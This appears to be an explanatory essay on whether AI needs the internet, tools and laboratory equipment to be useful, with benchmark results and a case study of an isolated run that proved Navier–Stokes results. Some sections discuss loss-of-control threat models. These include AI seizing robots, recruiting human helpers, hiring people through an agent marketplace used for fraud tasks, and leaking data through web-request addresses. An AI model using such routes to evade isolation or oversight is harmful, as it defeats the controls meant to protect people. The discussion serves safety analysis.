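# Whether Advanced AI Needs the Internet, Tools and Laboratory Equipment to Be Useful

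## What the claim says and how access can be divided up

Developers can run an advanced AI model on computers with no outside connections, or they can connect it to the internet, other software and machines. AI safety researchers have long discussed isolating models as a precaution, because a model that cannot reach the outside world has fewer ways to do damage there. The usual objection is that isolation makes a model less useful. In its strongest form, the objection is that research and engineering consist of looking things up, running design software, making parts and measuring what happens, so an AI system without the web, design tools, machine tools, robots and laboratory instruments can do very little of either, however intelligent it is. If that is right, isolating a powerful model removes most of its value.

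This objection combines several kinds of access, as the search for a new drug shows. Suppose a team wants a small molecule that blocks a protein involved in some disease. The team needs to know what biologists have already found out about the protein, which could come from a model's memory, stored papers or the live web. Proposing molecules and calculating how well each one might fit takes a computer that runs chemistry programs, but not necessarily a network connection. Checking whether a rival filed a patent on the best candidate last month takes an up-to-date database. A supplier then has to deliver ingredients, a chemist or a robot has to make the compound, and an instrument has to measure whether it binds to the protein and whether it poisons liver cells. Animal tests, patient trials and manufacturing come after that. An AI system could take part in every step, but each requires a different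 kind of connection, and at several of them a person can take the place of the connection. For example, a chemist can read the model's proposal off a screen, make the compound and type in the result.

### Language models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Its output is still mostly text, which does nothing by itself. To let the model use tools, developers add software that treats some of its output as commands. The model writes a search query or a short program, and the software runs it and returns the result to the model as more text. An agent is a model that repeats this process for many steps, taking an action and using the result to choose the next one.

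Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the research on agents, call the surrounding software the harness. They describe any such system by four parts,

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that hands over the authority to act. This is only bookkeeping, but it guards against a common muddle. When people call one system "more agentic" than another, they may mean that it has a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-running task or access to an environment where more is at stake. As Zhu and Cai point out, none of these implies the others. A model can reason superbly and have no authority to do anything, and a weak model can hold the passwords to everything.

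The harness also affects how skilled a model appears. One of Zhu and Cai's examples is SWE-agent, an early system that gave a language model purpose-built commands for searching, editing and testing code. Its 12.5% success rate on real software faults is now outdated, but its developers concluded that the choice of commands materially affected what the model did. This partly supports the objection, because taking tools away can lower performance even though the model keeps everything it learned in training. The size of the drop depends on the task and on which tools are removed.

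### Two pictures of a powerful AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the connections part of the definition. His account of "powerful AI" dates from 2024, and Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, repeats it word for word. The system he has in mind

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and programming;
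- has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", internet access among them, and can use them to take actions online, give directions to people, order materials and direct experiments;
- "does not just passively answer questions" but works by itself on tasks that last hours, days or weeks;
- has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer;
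- runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may slow it down;
- can put those copies to work separately or together.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition includes internet access and control over equipment as well as intelligence, so powerful AI in this sense needs the internet by definition. A more useful question is how much of the benefit would remain if the AI kept its intelligence but lost those connections.

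Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes a "virtual biologist" that would run experiments "by controlling lab robots or simply telling humans which experiments to run", much as a professor directs graduate students. He is emphatic that he does not mean a tool that merely analyses data other people have collected. Experiments are essential to his picture, but on this wording a direct connection between the model and the laboratory seems not to be.

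An older literature started instead with a machine that acts in the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed this design, which they called an Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but was still potentially dangerous. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) adds physical confinement to the definition, so that the system can affect the outside world only through a single output channel for answers. A prominent recent version, discussed in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system without goals of its own that would generate theories to explain data and use them to answer questions.

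"Oracle" describes what a system does and "isolated" describes what its computers connect to, so a system can be one without being the other. A question-answering system might search the live web before every reply. An agent might work for three weeks on a closed cluster, writing and testing thousands of programs, without sending any data outside. Giving up the network therefore does not require giving up the long autonomous tasks in Amodei's definition, or the millions of copies.

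### Four claims that travel together

The claim that AI needs access to be useful can mean at least four things, and people often treat an argument for one as an argument for the others.

The *knowledge claim* is that a model without access lacks information it needs. Its training ended on some date, it recalls rare facts unreliably, and its training data didn't include the team's own data. If missing information is the whole problem, documents solve it, and someone can bring them in on a disk.

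The *discovery claim* is that access is necessary for finding out things that nobody knows yet. For example, even a model that has read everything can't look up whether a newly invented molecule damages the liver. Someone has to measure it, though the claim doesn't specify whether that should be a technician or a robot under the model's control. The claim can be false in pure mathematics, where even a model that has read little can work from the axioms.

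The *production claim* concerns what happens after the answer is found. Before a drug formula can cure anyone, someone has to synthesise the drug, test it, get it approved and manufacture it. The formulas of many old medicines are public, so the knowledge and discovery are complete for those drugs, but the production claim still holds in full. However, the model does not have to control the factory that makes them.

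The last claim, the *competition claim*, is that a cautious developer would lose to its rivals because, even if an isolated model could do everything, a connected one might do it sooner or sell better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, make this point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* They observe that an AI with access to email and the web earns more, and they expect that if one company held back, control of the future would go to an AI from a more reckless one. (They also call an AI with no influence on the world at all "safe, but useless", but they are describing a machine kept under metres of concrete with nobody allowed near it, which is far more restrictive than letting people read its answers.) The competition claim could be true even if isolated models were enormously valuable, as long as connected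 ones were somewhat more valuable. It could also be false even if the other three claims were true, for instance if every developer had to follow the same rule, or if the slow part of the work was a clinical trial that takes everyone equally long.

None of the first three is enough to show that isolation removes most of a model's value. Each also needs the premise that people cannot supply the missing documents, measurements or manufacturing, or can do so only so slowly or expensively that the advantage disappears. Most of the disagreement is about this premise, and whether it holds may well differ for a proof, a processor and a vaccine.

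### Levels of access

Access also comes in degrees. The table sets out seven levels, with the drug search as the example.

| Level | What the model has | In the drug search |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Only its training and whatever people type in | Proposes molecules from memory |
| Code in a sandbox | A closed computing environment in which to run programs | Calculates how well each molecule fits the protein |
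| Frozen copy of the web | Stored pages and papers to search, with no live connection | Checks the literature up to the date of the copy |
| Human-run experiments | People who carry out the experiments it proposes and report back | A chemist makes ten compounds and types in the results |
| Live reading | A working connection for fetching current pages | Finds last week's patent filing |
| Live action | A connection for sending messages, buying things and running remote services | Orders ingredients and emails a contract laboratory |
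| Direct control of machines | Commands that go straight to instruments, robots or machine tools | Runs the synthesis robot overnight |

An isolated model runs on computers that have no live network connection and control no machines, so people carry questions in and answers out. The first four levels all fit this description, so an isolated model may still have a large library, a powerful computer and a staffed laboratory at its disposal. People debating "AI in a box" will quickly misunderstand each other if one side pictures such a model and the other pictures a closed-book chatbot.

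A live internet connection meant only for reading is also a narrow channel for sending information out. To fetch a page, a computer must send a request, and that request can carry information, for example in the text of the address.

Human-run experiments are hard to classify because the model's proposals end up changing things in the physical world. They belong with isolation because a person can refuse to carry out any proposal. This differs from a model with live access that can spend money online and hire people itself, which lets it get physical work done without a robot. Such hiring already happens on RentAHuman, an online marketplace described by Zhu and Cai, where a software agent can search for people, post a paid task, inspect the evidence that someone did it and release the payment. In one snapshot of 303 tasks from early 2026, researchers traced 99 to the channels that software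 uses rather than to the ordinary website. Tasks on the site included identity impersonation and credential fraud.

A model can have one level of access without having all the levels below it. For example, a laboratory could give a model direct control of a microscope without connecting it to the internet. Access also varies within each level. The benchmark in *Permission Denied* (2026), which measures how coding agents cope with restrictions, varies network connections, file access and administrator privileges separately. Each can be open, restricted or locked, which allows 27 combinations, not counting any access to laboratory equipment.

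Software companies already use levels of access like these. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run every task in its own sandbox, with a private copy of the files and limits on the network. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tiers. An agent in the lowest tier may only look at things, one in the middle tier may edit and test code inside an isolated workspace, and only the top tier adds network access, passwords and the power to publish or delete. The division between the middle and top tiers is close to the line between isolated and connected models, and engineers drew it for everyday reasons, such as stopping a program from deleting a customer's files by mistake.

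### Why connections matter for catastrophic risk

There is reason to limit an AI system's access because every connection that makes it more useful also gives it a way to act if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or gives a way to act to a person who wants to misuse it. For example, an account that can order ingredients for a medicine can also order ingredients for a poison. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists nine kinds of resource that an agent may be able to affect through its tools, including files, browser sessions, passwords, cloud services and physical machinery, and notes that one ordinary coding task can touch several of them at once.

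In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) centre their advice to governments on access. Loss of control here covers cases where people can no longer contain what an AI system does and, at the extreme, human extinction. They focus on what people can decide today rather than on a model's capabilities and inclinations, which nobody understands well enough yet. That includes the system's "affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities its surroundings offer for affecting the world, such as a printer on the network. It also includes the system's "permissions", meaning which of those affordances it may use, such as whether it may print.

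Some of these limits can be built into the equipment. For agents that operate instruments at large research facilities, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends putting the limits on movement, speed and exposure into the instrument's firmware or control system wherever possible, so that a faulty command fails regardless of what the agent intended.

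People disagree about how much protection comes from withholding machines in particular. Amodei considers the lack of a body the best counterargument to the fear that AI systems could take over, but he does not find it reassuring. He argues that such systems could seize existing robots, including self-driving cars, and that people often get things done through others they have never met. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. If they are right, the danger begins once humans run experiments for the AI, even though that arrangement still counts as isolation.

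Stix and colleagues propose that developers first ask whether the task needs each affordance. They also warn that future systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant more. The drug team's model might need a good library, a fast computer and a chemist's measurements, but not an email account.

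## Reading: from memory, a stored copy of the web, or the live web

The knowledge claim is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers can ask the same model the same questions with nothing to read, with stored documents, or with access to the live web, and compare the scores.

### What a model keeps from training

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and does not contain a copy of its training text. Training adjusts the parameters little by little so that the model gets better at predicting the next word, and the model can later recall only what those adjustments happened to preserve. It usually retains a fact that thousands of documents repeat, but often loses a melting point that appeared in one table in one paper. It also retains exact references poorly. It can learn what a citation looks like (a likely surname, journal and year) without retaining the particular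 one, and may then produce a convincing reference to a paper that does not exist. Anything newer than the training data is missing.

Recent models can still answer many hard questions without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a test of recent models on four sets of hard questions with every tool switched off. A model got credit for a question if at least one of its four attempts was right, which is generous because a user who receives four different answers can't tell which one is right. Across 24 pairings of model and question set, scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, a set meant to require long web searches, the best model scored 44.5% from memory.

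The same team then wrote 335 new questions that each depended on a fact less than 90 days old, and left out anything that had been big news. From memory alone, every model scored below 2%. Models with a search engine scored 25 to 40 points lower than they had on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets. The team attributes this to agents mostly guessing an answer from memory and using the web to confirm it. In a related test, more than half of the agents' search queries started from something in the model's own reasoning instead of something it had just read. Memory therefore matters even when a model has the web, because the model uses it to decide where to look.

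### Adding a library

Retrieval gives a model information that its memory lacks. The model searches a collection of documents, and the best-matching passages are added to the text it is working on. The collection can be the live web or files on a local disk, and the model receives text either way.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHop*, measured what an offline collection adds. They built 1,011 multiple-choice questions from 7,205 computer science papers. An agent starts from one paper and has to follow citations to one or two others that contain the answer, within a limit of 20 turns and 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Nineteen models took the test this way and also closed-book. These are some of the results:

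| Model | Closed-book | With the paper collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 73.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 57.3% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 48.6% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 56.4% |

DeepSeek-chat's closed-book score was below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because Park and colleagues wrote some of the wrong options to look plausible to a model working from memory. Sixteen of the nineteen models scored higher with the papers. The other three scored lower, including Gemini-3 Flash, which ran out of tokens before giving an answer on nearly a third of the questions.

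When Park and colleagues removed keyword search, so that an agent could only follow references from paper to paper, GPT-5.3 codex still scored 79.3%. Most of the gain therefore did not come from keyword search. The leading commercial models averaged 57.5% closed-book on questions about the least-cited quarter of the papers and 54.4% on the most-cited quarter. This complicates the idea that models remember famous work and forget the rest, but every paper came from one of nine major conferences, so even the least-cited ones were hardly obscure.

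Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SciLENS*, stored about 12 million academic records on their own machines, added tools for searching them and tracing citations, and trained a fairly small open model to use those tools. No model in their comparisons had web access. On SciFact, a test of checking scientific claims against the literature, their system scored 88.9%, against 80.3% for GPT-5.2 with the same library. Without retrieval, their system's score fell to 15.1%. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, removing retrieval lowered its score from 77.5% to 11.1%.

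Those collapses probably exaggerate how little the model knows. PubMedQA questions originally allowed only three answers (yes, no and maybe), so 11% is worse than guessing. The agent seems to have failed more because it had learned to search and no longer could than because it lacked knowledge. The library was not enough by itself either. Before the extra training, the same underlying model scored 14.4% on SciFact with every tool available.

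An incomplete library can be worse than none. In another experiment in *LiveBrowseComp*, six models searched a stored collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% without search. They seem to have followed misleading documents away from answers they could have given from memory. This is a reason to copy too much rather than too little when stocking an isolated model's library, and to train the model to notice when a search has failed.

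Neither AgentHop nor SciLENS includes a run with the live web. They show that a model can do much better with a stored collection than from memory alone, but not how close this comes to its performance with a live connection.

### Discovery by reading alone

Somebody has already written down the answers to all these questions. Reading can sometimes also lead to new answers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson described "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published facts but that nobody has drawn because the facts are in separate literatures with different readers.

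Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off much of the blood flow to the fingers and toes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that one group of papers linked the syndrome to thicker blood and to platelets (the cells that form clots) sticking together. Another group found that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. Swanson was the first to connect the two groups, and he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

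This reasoning is often called the A-B-C model. One literature links A (fish oil) to B (blood thickness and platelets), another links B to C (Raynaud's), and the link from A to C is the candidate discovery. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) reconstructs the two literatures as of the end of November 1985 and finds 1,273 records with Raynaud's in the title and 153 with fish oil, which is not an enormous amount to read. Swanson later used the same approach to link magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven connections that researchers had neglected.

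This method doesn't need a live connection. The papers were already in libraries, but no reader knew both sets. A model with a large stored copy of the web could look for such pairs across far more fields than any person could read.

The weakness is that a large enough literature links almost everything to everything else, and most of the links mean nothing. Reading can suggest a treatment, such as Swanson's fish oil, but someone still has to test it on patients. DiGiacomo and colleagues did that, and *Scientometric analysis and knowledge mapping of literature-based discovery (1986-2020)* (2020) counts Swanson's hypothesis as verified.

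### Forty recently solved problems

A proof can settle a mathematical question without patients, so mathematics is a good field for asking how much reading contributes to finding something new. For *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected research problems that were open at the start of 2026 and had been solved by September, often by an AI system. They gave seven AI agents 40 of these problems and ten that were still open. A solution counted only if it was a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and two independent checkers accepted it.

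Each attempt took place in a fresh sandbox with Lean, its library of known mathematics, and Python, so agents in every condition could calculate and test their proofs. The conditions differed only in what the agents could read. Closed-book agents could look nothing up. Agents with frozen retrieval could search preprints, Wikipedia, a scholarly index and the forum MathOverflow as they stood before 6 January 2026, a date earlier than any of the solutions. Agents in the remaining condition could use the live web, and a log recorded every address they visited.

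An attempt could last three hours, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes. Yao and colleagues therefore ran everything again with software that kept restarting the agent and showing it the time left. The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 40, in this second round.

| Agent | Closed-book | Frozen retrieval | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
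| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Over both rounds, the agents made 560 attempts at the solved problems in each condition. They succeeded 28 times closed-book, 25 times with frozen retrieval and 181 times with the live web.

Agents did far better with live access, but in 167 of the 181 live-web successes, the agent had fetched a published solution, often a finished Lean proof that it could adapt. Erdős Problem 152, a question about sums of whole numbers, is typical. No agent solved it in 28 attempts without the live web. With the live web, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent had opened the problem's web page or its discussion thread, which links to a proof that a Google DeepMind system had found by early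 April.

For someone who only needs the theorem, finding a published proof is the right thing to do, and being able to find recent ones is a real advantage of up-to-date access. But finding a published proof is almost no evidence about whether live access helps anyone discover one. It also doesn't show that the live connection itself made the difference. Yao and colleagues chose a frozen copy of the web older than every solution, so it could not contain the answers. A copy made in October 2026 would have contained many of the same solution pages, and an agent could have adapted the same proofs offline. They did not test a recent copy, which would have been the most informative comparison for judging the effect of isolation.

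The old copy of the web gave no consistent benefit. Perhaps the relevant mathematics was already in the models' memory, or perhaps searching left less time for proving. The restarts helped more, raising the number of closed-book successes from 9 to 19.

Even so, real rediscovery was rare. The 53 successes without the live web covered only eight problems, and 44 of those successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. Yao and colleagues rated 21 of the forty problems as central conjectures in their fields, and without the live web the agents solved only one of these, one time.

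Three hours on five processor cores is little computing time for a research problem, and each agent had only one attempt per problem in each condition and round. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to working from memory, because a problem's statement contains almost everything the answer depends on. In medicine or engineering, where an answer can depend on one measured value in one paper, a stored copy of the web would probably have helped more.

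### The Navier–Stokes run

One of the forty problems is the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been among the most famous open questions in mathematics. The system that solved it had roughly the same kinds of access as the frozen-retrieval agents but vastly more computing power.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0,

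where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The equation on the right means that the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a place where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. A and B state that without an outside force the motion always stays smooth, and C and D state that it can break down under some smooth force.

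OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved statements C and D of the problem. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set an unreleased model to work on all the problems still open. The agents could read a cached version of the internet and run code. OpenAI lists isolation among the safeguards it kept in place throughout.

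Staff gave the four versions to separate groups of agents, along with some easier problems. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. About 100 agents worked on it for roughly 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can produce a singularity with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler result. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

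The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote some 130 billion tokens. They produced a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts the cost of the computing at several million dollars and ranks the proof as easily the most important that an AI model had found up to then. The agents worked for less than 880,000 hours in total, because staff added some of them along the way, but an agent in the experiment by Yao and colleagues had only three hours.

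So a system without live web access solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years. It had help from people, and the most important help came from work done before the run. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way of attacking such problems by pure analysis, when most of the field relied on computer simulations. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a new solution that contains a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force in their construction was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. That gap remained to be closed, and the AI-assisted work relied heavily on theirs, according to Quanta Magazine.

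The rumours helped in a different way. Hearing that a problem has been solved suggests that it is within reach, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars on it. OpenAI later concluded that the rumour had started with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had used several AI models to prove a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. The rumour was therefore partly wrong, though the problem they had solved was a related one.

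How much else reached OpenAI is in dispute. Buckmaster alleged that the company had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, and that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied using their prompts or proofs. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it. It also says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

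If hints did get in that way, the run is weaker evidence of what isolated agents can find unaided. It still wouldn't show that they needed a live connection, since prompts and training data also reach an isolated model. OpenAI didn't compare the run with one that had live access, so it is unknown whether such access would have made the work faster or cheaper.

### How fast a stored copy ages

The available evidence suggests that how quickly a stored copy of the web loses its value depends heavily on the question being asked. A more direct test would be to give the same agents copies of different ages and ask them new questions.

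Background knowledge seems to age slowly. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a program that looks for growing research topics in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. The annual copy it used held just under 40 million records. By early October 2026, updates to PubMed had added 1.2 million records, about 3%, and replaced another 1.3 million. When the researchers ran the program again on the updated database, it picked the same twenty topics for 2025, though eight changed position. That is reassuring, but an older copy already covers 2025 well.

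Software documentation changes quickly, but newer versions can still answer old questions. *Still Fresh?* (2026) checked 203 technical questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, against a later snapshot of the relevant code and documentation, taken in October 2025. All but one still had supporting documents, in some cases because the relevant functions had moved to a competing toolkit. The study did not test whether old pages can answer new questions, which is the problem an isolated model faces.

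At the frontier of a fast-moving field, a stored copy of the web can go out of date within weeks. Of the 110 recently solved problems in the full collection by Yao and colleagues, 34 have solutions dated between January and June 2026 and 76 between July and September. A mathematician or a model relying on a copy from the end of June would have wrongly treated all 76 as open. AI is part of the reason, since the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics in 14 cases from the first half of the year and 41 from the following three months. If this trend continues, copies of the mathematical literature will go out of date faster and faster.

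A stored copy of the web lacks facts that emerged after it was made. A copy more than 90 days old could not have contained the answers to any of the new questions in *LiveBrowseComp*.

These are reasons to replace the copy often, and a weekly delivery on disk would do that without connecting the model to the internet. The drug team in the earlier example would then work from literature a few days old. That delay would matter if a rival had filed a patent yesterday, but much less if the team was trying to understand how a protein folds.

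### What a stored copy leaves out

Some information was never on a page that could be copied. A chemical supplier's price and delivery date depend on today's stock, and the supplier may not set a price for an unusual compound until a customer asks. An isolated model can estimate both from last month's catalogue, but someone has to get the actual quote before the team commits any money.

Saving a web page also doesn't save any remote service it relies on. For example, a website that predicts how a molecule will behave may run the program on its owner's computers. Sometimes the team can install the same software locally. If the owner won't release it, a person has to submit each molecule and bring back the result, which is practical for ten molecules but not for ten million.

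Correspondence is harder to replace, because much of what researchers know is never published. A published method may leave out a detail needed to make it work, and the quickest way to find it is to write to the person who did the work. A colleague can send that email for an isolated model and type in the reply, but each exchange takes a day or two.

Reading the live web would not have filled this gap either. Buckmaster and Alpöge did not publish their Euler proof until the night of 7 September 2026, so no agent could have found it by browsing before then. OpenAI heard about the proof by word of mouth, and the news influenced the agents' work because staff then decided which problems to give them.

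## Running code and checking proofs on a closed computer

A computer can run a program that an AI model has written without an internet connection. The output is a consequence of the model's own code, so it is a different kind of information from web search results, which other people wrote. People tend to treat running programs and searching the web as one capability because commercial chatbots usually offer them together.

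### Propose, test, revise

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers, and supplies a few tests. The model writes a version that sorts the list and returns the middle entry. The sandbox runs the program on the tests. It gets a list of five numbers right, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The sandbox adds this mismatch to the model's input, and the model writes a new version that averages the two middle entries when the list has an even length. The cycle repeats until every test passes or the time runs out.

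The program, the tests and the software that runs them are all files on one disk, so none of these steps needs a network. The tools do need a connection to the model. In the experiments described below, commercial models ran on their providers' servers, and the researchers disconnected only the tools. A developer isolating its own model would put the model and the tools on the same closed cluster.

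Running code and checking proofs on a closed computer helps a model catch its mistakes, which are more likely in longer work. If each line of a 300-line program had an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake, the chance that every line was correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Real mistakes are not independent, so this is only an illustration. But a test that points to the faulty line lets the model fix that line instead of having to get all 300 right on the first try. These checks don't teach the model anything about the outside world, and a perfect reasoner could have predicted every result.

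### Formal proofs with and without feedback

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this feedback helps in mathematics. Experts wrote formal statements of 341 theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language, and left the proofs blank. The theorems came from 24 advanced textbooks and sets of lecture notes. An agent received each proof in ordinary language and had to translate it into Lean, writing any definitions and intermediate results missing from Mathlib, Lean's standard library.

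The agents could edit files, search Mathlib, test fragments of Lean code in a scratchpad, and run a build, which compiles the whole solution and lists the errors. None of these tools could reach the network. Each attempt was limited to $200 worth of the model's time. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, proved 281 of the 341 theorems.

Arnal and colleagues then took the 230 tasks with only one missing proof and asked two other models to write the proof in a single answer, without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of them, down from the 163 it had solved as an agent. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 3, down from 148.

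In that comparison, a model that must answer in one reply loses both its tools and the chance to reread its work and try a different approach. A second experiment, on 72 tasks, kept the long working sessions and removed only particular tools. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
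| No scratchpad | 45 | 36 |
| No library search tool | 44 | 35 |
| No build | 39 | 24 |
| Neither scratchpad nor build | 4 | 1 |
| File editing only | 1 | 1 |

Removing the scratchpad or the search tool made almost no difference, partly because the agents found substitutes. Without the build, for instance, Sol recreated it through the scratchpad on 26 of the 72 tasks. When both ways of running Lean were removed, the agents could still revise until the budget ran out, but they could not check whether a revision had worked, and nearly all their successes disappeared. Each reduced set of tools was run only once, but this drop is far larger than the differences between the repeated runs.

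In a typical attempt with all tools, Sol ran the scratchpad 36 times and the build 20 times, and Gemini ran them about 107 and 69 times. A colleague can stand in for a missing connection by delivering a disk of papers once a week, but relaying checks this often would be too slow. If someone had to carry each of Sol's 56 or so checks to another machine, at ten minutes a trip, a single theorem would involve more than nine hours of waiting. The checker therefore has to be inside the closed system with the model.

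Reading the textbook mattered much less. Arnal and colleagues also ran all 341 tasks with and without the textbook passages, apparently at lower reasoning settings than in the main test. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 with the book and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 and 133. The book helped with some theorems. Opus proved Rouché's theorem, a result about counting the zeros of a function, only when it could follow the book's plan. It proved two other theorems only without the book, because the book's argument translated badly into Lean. All the sources are openly available, so much of this mathematics was probably in the models' training data.

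These agents did nearly as well without the book's proof, so they often knew an argument or could find one. But they couldn't write hundreds of lines without checking them, in a language where one wrong symbol invalidates the whole proof. The single-answer scores therefore don't show that models cannot do mathematics without tools.

Persistence mattered too, as it did when Yao and colleagues restarted their agents. If an agent stopped before using a tenth of its budget, the software normally prompted it to continue. Without this rule, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have solved 141 tasks instead of 180, and Gemini 138 instead of 179. But Claude Opus 4.8 was prompted to continue 134 times and never went on to solve the task.

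### Calculations in theoretical physics

AutoformBench kept the network off and varied the tools. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did roughly the reverse. Its 50 unpublished problems came from specialists in theoretical physics, and each has an answer that is easy to verify but hard to guess. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day.

Agents in both conditions could write and run programs for numerical work and algebra on a small virtual machine with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory. Those in the "realistic" condition could also search the web, while those in the "isolated" condition had no outside connection except to the model's provider.

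| Agent | Local tools and web | Local tools only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

In total, the agents solved 177 of a possible 250 problems with the web and 174 without it. Each agent had only one run per condition, and Chandra and colleagues consider the differences well within the statistical uncertainty. The cost was also similar. Running Astra on all 50 problems cost $116 with the web and $95 without it.

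One of the problems asks for the Page time of a black string (a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension), a moment defined by comparing two kinds of surface in that space. A published paper works out a similar case in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. A human solver would find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care near the end points, where they are hard to solve numerically. An isolated agent has to recall or rederive the equations before writing the program. Without the web, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all got the problem wrong because they calculated lengths instead of areas. Across the whole set, however, isolation made little difference to the scores, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from published papers. Chandra and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have memorised much of the physics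 literature.

With the web, Gemini and GLM got the black-string problem wrong in a different way, by using the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Opus used the starting data from the relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question, a mistake it did not make without the web. But Astra failed three additional problems without the web, wrongly declaring two of them impossible to solve.

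The problems are a fairly narrow sample of what physicists do. Most extend a known result by known methods, and Chandra and colleagues note that physicists also build theories and decide which questions are worth asking. Some of the experts had used AI tools while preparing their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked. But several of Astra's answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the experts' own solutions contained errors that Astra had avoided.

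No agent attempted these problems without local tools, so the scores don't measure how much the tools contributed. A physics agent has no equivalent of Lean to certify its final number, but it can rerun a calculation on a finer grid or compare it with a simple case whose answer it knows. These checks are weaker than a formal proof, but they also work offline.

### New results in mathematics

Some discoveries seem to have needed no testing along the way. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled a question about distances that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Place n points in a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős showed that a cleverly scaled grid gives roughly

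n^(1 + C/log log n)

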